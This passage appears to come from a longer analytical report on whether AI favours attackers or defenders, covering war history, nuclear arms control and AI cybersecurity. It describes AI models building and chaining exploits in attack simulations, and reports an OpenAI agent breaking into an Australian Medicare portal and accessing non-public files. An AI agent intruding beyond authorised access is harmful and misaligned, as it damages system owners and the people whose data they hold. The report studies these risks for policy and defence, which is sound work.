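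Attack was harder before Napoleon than after him. Military engineers such as Vauban, who worked for Louis XIV, built fortresses that could withstand artillery. An invader who marched past one exposed his supply lines, and one who stopped to besiege it could lose most of the year. Many soldiers served unwillingly and deserted if their officers let them forage alone. Frederick the Great concluded that even a very successful prince could expect to gain only a small frontier town or some land that would not repay the cost of taking it. After Napoleon, mass armies, better roads and then railways allowed one or two battles to decide a war. Yet the great powers fought one another less than a third as often as before, whereas offence-defence theory predicts more war when attack is easier.

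Fearon argues that war is a bigger gamble when attack is easy. Rulers will be more careful, and fight less often, if an enemy army might reach the capital than if they can lose only a frontier town.

In his numerical example, a more decisive war leaves more room for a settlement. A state values a share *x* of its region at √*x*, so it cares more about keeping its last tenth than about gaining another tenth. If total victory and total defeat are the only outcomes and are equally likely, fighting is worth (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5, the same as peacefully holding 25% of the region (√0.25 = 0.5). If victory, defeat and a stalemate that leaves each side with half are equally likely, fighting is worth (1 + 0 + 0.71) ÷ 3 = 0.57, the same as holding 32%. When two such states share the region, both prefer peace under any division between 25–75 and 75–25 in the first case, but only between 32–68 and 68–32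 in the second.

The fate of defeated rulers fits this. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no great-power monarch lost the throne because of a war. Fearon cites a study of 1815–1975 in which 29.5% of the regimes that lost a war fell violently during it or within three years, as did 44% of those that lost a war they had started. Great powers also seem to have become more careful in choosing their wars. They won slightly more than half of the wars they started before 1800, and 73.6% of those they started in the nineteenth century.

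Van Evera accepts Fearon's logic but finds very few leaders who gave easy attack as a reason for caution. Fearon's measure is also open to doubt. He treats short, decisive wars as a sign that attack was easy, but Nilsson (2012), in *Offense–Defense Balance, War Duration, and the Security Dilemma*, found that the lengths of wars fought between 1817 and 1992 did not match the theory's predictions. Fearon himself mentions two facts that support the standard theory. Nuclear weapons, which make conquest harder, have coincided with peace among the great powers, and 59 of the 67 wars between states since 1815 involved neighbours or countries less than 150 miles apart by sea. Distance makes attack harder, though neighbours also have more to quarrel about.

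Fearon's mechanism would restrain a government that might lose everything in a war over AI, but not the hidden attacker in Herd's scenario, who expects no retaliation, or someone who does not mind dying.

### Whether technology decides the balance at all

The usual rule is that technologies that improve mobility help attackers and those that improve firepower help defenders. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, tested such ideas on railways, improved artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. He concluded that technology can occasionally favour attack or defence, but that beliefs about which one it favours have little effect on the likelihood of war.

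The tank shows how hard it is to judge whether a technology favours attack or defence. German tanks overran France in 1940, so historians often describe the 1930s as a time when attack had the advantage. But in the 1970s and 1980s, when NATO and the Warsaw Pact both had large tank forces, analysts thought their front in Europe favoured defence. Fearon argues that Germany had worked out how to use tanks before its enemies did. This made Germany more powerful without making attack easier for everyone. A laboratory that is first to use AI agents well in cyberattacks might have a similar lead, which observers could easily mistake for a permanent offence advantage.

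Biddle (2001), in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, centres the theory on the strategies and tactics that armies choose. In his tests, these choices explain the balance better than technology does. According to a review titled *Military Power* (2005), his later book argues that how an army uses its forces matters as much as its size or the quality of its weapons. This fits Corsi and colleagues' view that access, safeguards and law help to determine whom an AI system favours.

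Statistical tests disagree about whether the offence-defence balance has an important effect on conflict. Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-defense theory*, modelled the number of wars and lesser military disputes across the international system over time. Their results cast doubt on the claim that changes in the balance have an important effect, and other theories of international relations did better. Adams, in *Attack and Conquer?*, studied great powers and nuclear states between 1800 and 1997 and found nearly the opposite, with technology significantly predicting both attack and conquest. The two tests cover different states and outcomes. Adams also treats deterrence as a third condition alongside offence and defence, so the answer can depend on how a researcher classifies nuclear weapons.

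*When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) suggests that the offence-defence balance affects whether a state that already has a reason to fight expects attacking to be worthwhile, but does not supply that reason. This effect is enough for the instability argument, which assumes that some holder of AI will have a reason to attack. It would also mean that we cannot predict how soon or how often anyone will attack from an offence advantage alone.

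### Cannon, fortresses and the number of states

An offence advantage might reduce the number of rulers even if it does not make wars more frequent. Gunpowder is the usual example. In the fifteenth century, heavy siege guns began to break castle walls that had protected local lords for generations. By the sociologist Charles Tilly's count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Kings conquering their neighbours with cannon could explain this decline, but the count alone does not establish the cause.

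The dates fit this story badly. Engineers responded to siege guns with low, thick, angled walls, and Fearon writes that by the seventeenth century these had more than cancelled the guns' effect. The historian Michael Howard, whom he cites, thinks defence was already strong again by 1525. Small states survived for centuries afterwards, and Germany still had about 300 territories in the late eighteenth century. The Napoleonic Wars and the settlement that followed reduced them to 39, and Prussia's wars brought most of those into one empire by 1871. Much of the consolidation therefore came in two short bursts, long after the first siege guns. Van Evera classifies both periods as favouring attack, although the reason in the second was mostly diplomatic.

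Large states may have gained power as much because war was expensive as because attack was easy. Cannon, modern fortresses and permanent armies all cost more than a minor ruler could raise, which favoured large states whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. With AI, too, power could become concentrated in a few hands even where defenders have the advantage, if good defence needs huge data centres.

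Consolidation has not continued in the nuclear age. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, mainly because colonial empires broke up. Some of the new members are tiny, and most survive without nuclear weapons of their own.

### Why a steady death rate may mislead

Some AI optimists doubt that technology changes the offence-defence balance much. By one reconstruction, the share of the world's population that died in war each year swung widely between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, even as armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken down the internet. Sequencing a human genome costs about a millionth of what it once did, but biological attacks have not noticeably increased. A possible explanation is that almost every attacker also has something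 to defend, so the people who develop new weapons have reason to develop protection against them.

This evidence puts some burden of proof on anyone who says the next technology will be different. But deaths in war are a poor measure of the offence-defence balance. Trench warfare in the First World War favoured defence and killed millions, while a one-sided conquest may end quickly with few deaths. Averages over centuries also hide temporary advantages for offence, which can be enough to destroy or subjugate a people even if defence later recovers.

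The average is also a poor guide to the worst cases. In the same reconstruction, wars that killed more than one person in 1,000 worldwide first appear after 1600 and then recur. That may not be a real trend, because a few enormous wars dominate the figures and could have fallen late by chance. Individuals may also have gained more from new weapons than states have. With explosives or a rapid-fire gun, one person can kill far more people in a few minutes than with a sword, even if armies remain evenly matched.

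The historical record also can't include a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. If 1,000 civilisations each had a 1% chance per year of destroying itself, about 450 would survive after 80 years (1,000 × 0.99⁸⁰), and historians in all of them would find no such catastrophe in their records. A clean record is still some evidence of safety, because safe civilisations are more likely to have one, but it can't rule out a risk of this size.

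### Nuclear weapons without a world government

Nuclear weapons are the strongest evidence against the claim that an extreme advantage for destruction must soon lead to ruin or a single ruler. Nine states have them, no world government controls them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

The stability took time to develop. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts that the United States had a large lead in the 1940s and 1950s and tried to keep it. As the lead shrank, both superpowers came to rely on second-strike capability, and by the early 1960s neither could expect to win a nuclear war. Van Evera argues that second-strike capability was possible because nuclear weapons are small, light and cheap for the damage they do, so a state can hide or protect enough of them to retaliate.

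Fearon was cautious about attributing the peace between great powers entirely to nuclear weapons. Great powers fought one another about 18 times per century before 1800 and about five times per century after Napoleon, so the decline began long before nuclear weapons existed. Europe also had no major war between great powers from 1815 to 1853 or from 1871 to 1914. When he wrote, the nuclear peace had lasted 51 years, not much longer than the second of these periods. It has now lasted 81 years, or 73 if the fighting between American and Chinese troops in Korea counts as a great-power war, which somewhat strengthens the case for deterrence.

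Luck also played a part. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the US Navy dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 sunlight on clouds caused Soviet satellites to report five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Deterrence gave these men reasons to hesitate, but it had also created the situations in which so much depended on one person's decision.

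### The failure of the Baruch Plan

In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its envoy Bernard Baruch asked the United Nations to create an international body that would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Few governments have come so close to proposing a dominant world authority, even one limited to a single technology.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. According to one of them, by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, the shock of the bomb gave respectability to ideas that would normally have seemed naive, and powerful people seriously considered giving up their monopoly. The idea of giving it up then lost support because of growing hostility between the superpowers, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring.

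The order of the steps was a particular problem. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working, and the Soviet Union would have to accept inspections and give up its veto over punishments. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is also in Hatz's review, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

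Proposals for a Western coalition to reach superintelligence first and then offer China a share of the benefits have the same weakness as the Baruch Plan. The rival must disarm, or stop trying to build the weapon, while the leader still holds it. Stalin's government may have wanted a bomb whatever the terms, so the Baruch Plan does not show that every such offer will fail. But it does suggest that the best time to offer to share an advantage is before anyone has it.

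### Inspections and secrets in the test-ban talks

Later agreements were narrower. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so enforcing the ban would require inspections of suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty each government would tolerate, not technical calculations. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the hardest to verify, and both countries continued them for decades.

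More inspections would have made cheating harder but spying easier. Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because an agreement needs enough openness to show that each side is complying, but that openness may also show an enemy where to strike.

Technology can sometimes help inspectors tell banned weapons from permitted ones. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, with little disruption to the bases. But even successful treaties last only while governments want them. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

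### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to prevent this. States without the weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The five states that had already tested them promised to work towards disarmament.

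Almost every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in nearly sixty years the number of nuclear-armed states has risen only to nine. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built a few weapons and then dismantled them. The treaty was not the only cause of this restraint. Many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead, and others could not afford one. Inspections had serious gaps. Iraq was a member when it began a secret weapons programme, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991.

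Still, this is a clear example of enforced limits that slowed proliferation without a world government. It was also unequal from the start, because a few states kept what they denied to everyone else. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think it became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from keeping others out. They doubt a similar agreement on AI is likely until the leading powers agree on what stability would look like.

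### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further on paper, banning a whole class of weapons for everyone, including the superpowers, but it provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed infected meat, and Moscow did not admit the leak until 1992.

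A programme of that size stayed largely hidden because a germ weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory and uses much of the same equipment, while a nuclear bomb programme needs enrichment plants or reactors, which are harder to hide. Years of talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheating while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defensive research, the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

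The Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop its largest violation, but no large biological war followed. Germs are hard to aim and may spread back to the attacker, and both superpowers could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Violating a ban on AI might likewise not lead immediately to a catastrophic attack. The precedent is less reassuring about small groups, because they are harder to deter.

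### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and owned everything needed to make them, whereas private companies lead AI development. These companies compete for customers, keep commercial secrets and may not share their governments' view of the national interest. A treaty on AI would therefore have to bind businesses as well as armies, although a government can inspect companies on its own territory without a rival's permission.

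AI is also easy to copy. Someone who steals a model's weights can make as many copies as they like and run them on suitable computers, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium for each bomb. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. The philosopher Toby Ord, another of the writers in Hatz's review, infers that a leading AI project's main ideas would also leak, leaving it little time to work on safety before rivals caught up.

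Nuclear inspectors can rely on a physical difference between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most power stations use uranium enriched to about 3–5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. There is no such measurement for AI. Fujimoto and Benz add that researchers cannot yet detect harmful abilities by examining a model's internals well enough to convince all experts. AI also changes much faster than missiles did, so by the time negotiators agree on a rule, the systems it covers might no longer be in use.

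Mutual vulnerability may also be missing in AI. The Cold War superpowers accepted arms limits when neither could hope to escape retaliation. Daley thinks the United States and China might both welcome early warning of each other's largest training runs if neither expects a small lead to last. But a country that expects its lead to become permanent would be worse off giving that warning.

Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The biological case may be the better guide to some parts of the problem. While a developer is training a large model, inspectors could look for chips, buildings and power lines, much as they look for enrichment plants. Once the weights exist, a cheat could hide a copy on a few small drives, and many honest users might have the same model.

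## Whether AI favours attackers or defenders in computer security

People already use AI both to break into computer systems and to protect them, so computer security offers more direct evidence than history does of how AI might change conflict. This evidence does not show a general advantage for either side. The clearest danger is that attackers can use a new tool as soon as they have it, while many defenders respond slowly or not at all.

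### Why frequent break-ins do not settle the question

Many policymakers assume that attack has the advantage in cyberspace, because break-ins are so common. Rebecca Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, objected that this belief rested on no clear definition or measurement. Instead of comparing costs alone, Slayton compares what each side gains after paying its costs:

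(benefit of attack − cost of attack) compared with (benefit of defence − cost of defence)

The costs of attack and defence depend on how complicated each side's goals are and how well its organisation manages complicated technology. Stealing a customer list is a simple goal, but an attacker who wants to damage factory machinery unnoticed must understand the machinery as well as the computers that run it. Engineers often pass this knowledge to one another without writing it down, so hackers cannot simply copy it.

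Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment plants. It probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, mainly because of the intelligence they needed, and it delayed Iran's programme by less than three months. But both sides cared far more about the programme than about the money. If an attack costs 200 million dollars and the defence against it costs 50 million, the cost ratio favours the defence, but a government that values success at a billion dollars will still attack.

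Slayton concludes that it makes sense to discuss the offence-defence balance only for a specific operation between specific adversaries. That is a good reason to distrust any single verdict on computer security as a whole, including Otto and SammyDMartin's estimate that it moderately favours attackers. But Slayton wrote before AI could do much hacking. Skilled labour made up most of the cost of Stuxnet for both sides, and AI may now make some of that labour much cheaper.

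### Eighteen asymmetries

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do, and asked how AI might affect each. These are the defenders' advantages:

| Defenders' advantage | What AI could change |
|---|---|
| They design their own networks | Small organisations could get expert help, and more software could be provably secure |
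| They can limit the damage in advance, for instance with backups and manual controls | AI could find overlooked risks, but people who no longer run a system may forget how |
| They can watch their own networks | AI could check far more of the data, though attackers may deceive it |
| They can use as much computing power as they can afford | Attackers inside a network may have to use small models to avoid notice |
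| Attackers must usually get past several defences | Defenders could manage more layers, but would face more and faster attempts |
| They outnumber attackers and share what they learn | AI could speed up sharing, but also multiply the attackers |
| Attacks take time | Months of preparation could shrink to weeks or days |
| Attackers risk retaliation | More reliable tools could make leaders readier to attack |
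| Most attacks are illegal | Probably little |

The attackers have these:

| Attackers' advantage | What AI could change |
|---|---|
| They need only one success | They could make many more attempts |
| They choose their victims | There could be more software to attack, but fewer easy targets |
| They choose the moment | Both sides could react faster, and defenders have more room to improve |
| They choose the goal | AI could supply rare knowledge about a victim's systems |
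| Their victims are easy to find | AI could help defenders find the attackers too |
| Defenders must keep their systems running | AI could test updates before anyone installs them |
| Defenders have more bureaucracy | Slow approvals would matter more as attacks speed up |
| Many programs repeat the same mistake | AI could copy its own mistakes widely, or vary its code to avoid this |
| Many systems depend on a few components | Greater complexity could create more of these weak points |

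Lohn calls the assessments preliminary and does not weigh the arguments against one another, so the equal numbers on each side are not evidence that attack and defence are balanced. The lists do show that the same improvement in AI can help both sides, and that its effect often depends on whether defenders are free to act on what the AI finds.

One of Lohn's examples shows why better AI may not be enough to keep an attacker out. A strong defensive AI finds and blocks a million methods of attack, and a weaker attacking AI finds only a thousand. The attacker still has a way in if any of the thousand is not among the million. Suppose the defender has blocked 99.9% of all possible methods and the attacker's thousand are a random sample of them. The chance that at least one still works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But if the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one finds, the attacker has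 no way in. In this example, whether the two systems tend to find the same flaws therefore matters more than how good each system is.

### How many defences would stop a million attempts

Attackers have long used programs that copy themselves across the internet, but the copies all try the same thing. If a network stops one, it usually stops them all. AI could make each attempt different. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a paper for the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, models what would happen:

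*L* = 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)^*N*

Here *p* is the chance that a single defence fails to stop an attempt, *n* is the number of defences and *N* is the number of attempts. An attempt succeeds only if it gets past every defence, which has a probability of *pⁿ*. *L* is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. With defences that each fail 10% of the time, the results are:

| Defences | 1 attempt | 1,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
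|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 9 | Almost zero | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Adding a defence that fails 10% of the time offsets a tenfold increase in attempts. Even weak defences work if there are enough of them. In one of Lohn's examples, ten defences that each fail 43% of the time keep the risk from five attempts at about 0.1%. By the same formula, 27 such defences would keep the risk from five million attempts below 0.1%.

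The result holds only if the defences fail independently. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 finds a shortcut around all of them, such as a stolen administrator's password. A thousand attempts then have almost a 10% chance of finding one, and a million are almost certain to, however many layers there are. Otto and SammyDMartin describe this as the "Swiss cheese" problem. Removing shared weaknesses is therefore at least as important as the number of layers.

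Lohn also considers attackers that learn. If a defence stays broken once an attacker has beaten it, the attacker can defeat the layers one at a time, and the number of attempts needed rises only in proportion to the number of layers. Defenders then have to detect the attacker before it beats every layer. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences. Each defence takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. The chance that any of the attackers gets through undetected is less than 5%.

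Lohn points out that doubling the detection rate would cut this risk to about one in 100 million. But under the same formula, a breach is almost certain if the detection rate halves to 2.5%. An AI that is slightly better at avoiding notice could therefore undo a defence that looked very safe. The model doesn't account for the fact that a repair made after one attack may also stop the others, which would help defenders.

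Relative speed has a similar effect. Suppose defenders try to expel an intruder before it breaches the last layer of defence. Doubling the speed of both sides doesn't change the odds of each attempt, although attackers can make more attempts in the same time. With ten layers and evenly matched speeds, an attempt has about a 0.005% chance of success. If only the attackers become twice as fast, the chance rises to about 0.7%, roughly 150 times as high.

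### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software first. This was a practical test of Toner's adaptation buffer, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls the approach "differential access".

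Anthropic was less worried about the model's ability to find flaws than about its ability to use them in attacks. As Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, the model could turn flaws into exploits (working tools for an attack) and combine these into a complete attack.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models equally, partly because they used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests. Only one of the benchmarks deals explicitly with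 defence, so the index cannot show whether attackers or defenders gained more.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded each month at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so much of the increase may reflect more effort spent searching. The security company AISLE said that even some small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

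Results also varied with the state of the software. The cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks said leading AI models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already searched curl, and its lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview found more than they did. This is limited evidence that defenders can run out of flaws to fix in a well-maintained program.

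Tests of whole attacks gave a more worrying result. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI notes that it completed a simulation that no other model had finished, in three of ten attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that they were doubling every 4.7 months. Those rates multiply capabilities by almost three and almost six in a year, respectively. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster rate.

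But nobody was defending these simulated networks. In a Hacker News thread started by dgavey, *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a commenter quotes the institute's caveats that the networks did not respond to intrusions and that a model lost no points for setting off alarms. In Lohn's model of attackers that learn, the defence depends on detection, which the tests did not score.

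Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that companies among the first to use Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also still needed people to do part of the work. This limited what an unskilled attacker could do with such a model in May 2026, but it is weak protection against the next few generations of models.

Restricted access could not protect anyone for long either. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such abilities from malicious users. Glasswing gave its participants some time, and its value depends on what they repaired in that time.

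### An AI agent in a government system

In June 2026, in the best-known intrusion by an AI agent, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and accessed public and non-public files (Coker 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). The prime minister called the breach unacceptable and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by how slowly OpenAI had disclosed it. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age 2026) covers emails and texts that also reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

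The case proves that an agent can get into a real government system, which the simulations could not prove. It is much weaker evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders, because nobody knows how many similar attempts fail. The agent also belonged to a company rather than a criminal or an enemy state, so the case does not show how often malicious people succeed with such tools. The delay may be the more useful lesson, because defenders' ability to watch their own networks and share what they learn does not help them while they are unaware of an attack.

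### Proving that software is safe

Defenders usually look for flaws and repair them one by one. Formal verification gives a stronger guarantee by proving mathematically that a program cannot misbehave in a specified way. A computer checks every step of the proof.

Formal verification used to be far too expensive for ordinary software. The standard example is seL4, the core of a small operating system, which took about 20 person-years to verify, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, puts the total at about 25, including design and programming. People wrote the 200,000 lines of proof by hand.

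In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem published proofs for 123 widely used software libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Claude wrote the proofs and in the process found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The project began with existing tests that feed a library huge numbers of inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof covers every possible input, whereas tests can cover only a tiny fraction, because the number of different inputs just 100 bytes long has 241 digits.

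The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look somewhat stronger than it is. The guarantees apply to 239 test programs, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one kind of chip and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They rule out crashes and memory errors, but a program free of these can still have other security flaws, such as showing one patient's records to another.

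The following month, Google's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved more demanding properties. It used AI agents to verify the code that the messaging app Signal uses to encrypt conversations. The proofs show, among other things, that the code authenticates the people in a conversation and that stealing the current keys does not expose earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines describe the chip and define "secure".

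If that description is wrong, the guarantee is wrong too. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, but the point holds regardless. Proofs about software also can't stop an employee from giving away a password. Still, a proof permanently rules out a whole class of attacks on the code it covers, even by a more capable AI. This is the strongest evidence so far that AI could favour defence in the long run.

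### The cost of patching in a hurry

Most software has no such proof, so its users depend on patches, which are updates that repair known flaws. Patches can also do damage, and Lohn recalls one from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 that crashed computers around the world and grounded flights.

A string of failures in November 2026 drew attention to this risk. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists faults at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and others within a week. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. The government and most of the companies said they saw no sign of a cyberattack or a link between the failures, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own.

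AI did play an indirect part in at least one outage. It had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and the authorities had called for urgent updates. When an internal network at the National Security Agency went down on 17 November, the director of national intelligence said that some systems had failed to restart after this patching. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance. This is thin evidence for a trend, but it is easy to see how AI that finds flaws could lead to outages by prompting urgent updates.

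Suppose an update has a 2% chance of taking down a system if its owner installs it at once, and a 0.5% chance after a week of testing. If an outage and an attack would be equally bad, and the chance of an attack during that week is 1%, waiting is slightly safer (a 1.5% risk against 2%). If faster attackers raise the chance of an attack to 5%, the owner should install the update immediately and accept a higher risk of an outage. Faster attackers can therefore lead to more outages even among people they never attack.

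### Organisations that patch slowly

Large technology companies can search their own code with AI, test the repairs and install them quickly. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that most organisations are "trailing-edge", meaning that they use old software, employ few security staff and leave known flaws unrepaired. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

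Such neglect may have been rational. A criminal group has a limited number of skilled people and will not spend their time on a victim who is worth little. Suppose an attack on a small firm takes $10,000 of labour and has a 5% chance of producing a $100,000 ransom. The expected return is $5,000, so the attack would lose money on average. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes very profitable, even though the firm's computers are no easier to break into.

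AI also gives defenders less time to respond. The paper cites a 2017 finding that researchers took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into an exploit. A business that installs updates within two weeks would usually have been safe from an attacker who started work when the update was released. If AI can write the exploit in a day, the same business is exposed for 13 days. Matching today's best defenders will therefore not be enough.

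These firms tend to spend more on security only after an attack, and the customers whose data they lose bear much of the cost of a breach. Cheaper defensive tools alone will not fix either problem.

Lohn's 2025 paper describes a more hopeful possibility, in which widely available expert AI lets every organisation configure its systems as well as a large company does now. Small organisations might even be harder to attack than large ones because they have fewer systems to protect. This depends mostly on who does the work. A clinic with no security staff will gain little from a tool it must choose, buy and supervise, but it could gain a great deal if its software supplier used AI to fix the product before delivery and installed later updates automatically.

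### A passing advantage or a permanent one

Much of the attackers' current advantage comes from long-standing software flaws that AI can now find and defenders have not finished repairing. The offence-then-defence pattern in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models implies that this advantage would end if people ran the same tools on the world's important software and installed the repairs.

It would last if new flaws kept replacing the old ones. Suppose programmers add a fixed number of flaws to a system each month, and defenders find and repair a fixed share of those that exist. The number of flaws settles where additions and repairs are equal:

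| New flaws a month | Share repaired each month | Flaws in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 100 |
| 30 | 20% | 150 |
| 30 | 50% | 60 |

The first row might describe a system before AI. In the other two rows, AI helps programmers write so much more code that they add three times as many flaws. Defenders are worse off if AI only doubles the share of flaws they repair, but better off if it raises that share fivefold. Nobody has measured these rates across the economy. Proofs would help by reducing both new and old flaws.

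Some weaknesses would remain even then, because hardware flaws are difficult to repair and people will still fall for tricks. Lohn adds that AI systems are also easy to manipulate, and that making them more capable has historically given attackers more ways to deceive them. An organisation that replaces its staff with AI agents may therefore acquire new weaknesses as fast as the agents remove old ones.

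### Whether an advantage in computer security could be decisive

The instability argument requires an attack that destroys or subdues everyone else, not just frequent break-ins, and no cyberattack so far has come close to that. As Lohn notes, many analysts consider the effects of past attacks small and reversible, and cyberattacks played a fairly limited role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Even Stuxnet, an elaborate operation by two capable states, set Iran's nuclear programme back by less than three months.

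AI weakens two of the reasons for this. By one account, Russia's hackers achieved little in 2022 because they had too little time to prepare, and AI could shorten preparation. AI could also let one group attack power, water, hospitals and emergency services at once, and patients would die in hospitals without electricity. But a country can protect itself without better software by keeping backups, retaining manual controls and leaving its most dangerous systems off the internet. After the milder November failures, flights resumed the same day, although nobody was trying to keep the systems down.

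A state that survives a cyberattack can also retaliate with conventional or nuclear weapons. A cyberattack could decide a war between nuclear powers only if it disabled those weapons too, and their owners have a very strong reason to isolate them from outside networks. Disabling a rival's AI is more realistic, because data centres are digital throughout and must be connected to be useful. The owner could still restore the models from copies kept elsewhere, unless the attacker also found those copies or could strike again before the owner recovered.

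Backups can restore a hospital's lost records, but they cannot undo the theft of an AI model, because the thief still has a copy. One successful break-in could therefore give a dangerous capability to people whom every later safeguard was meant to exclude. If the stolen model could help them make a deadly pathogen, a weakness in computer security could lead to a biological attack from which recovery may be impossible.

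## Whether AI favours attackers in biology and war

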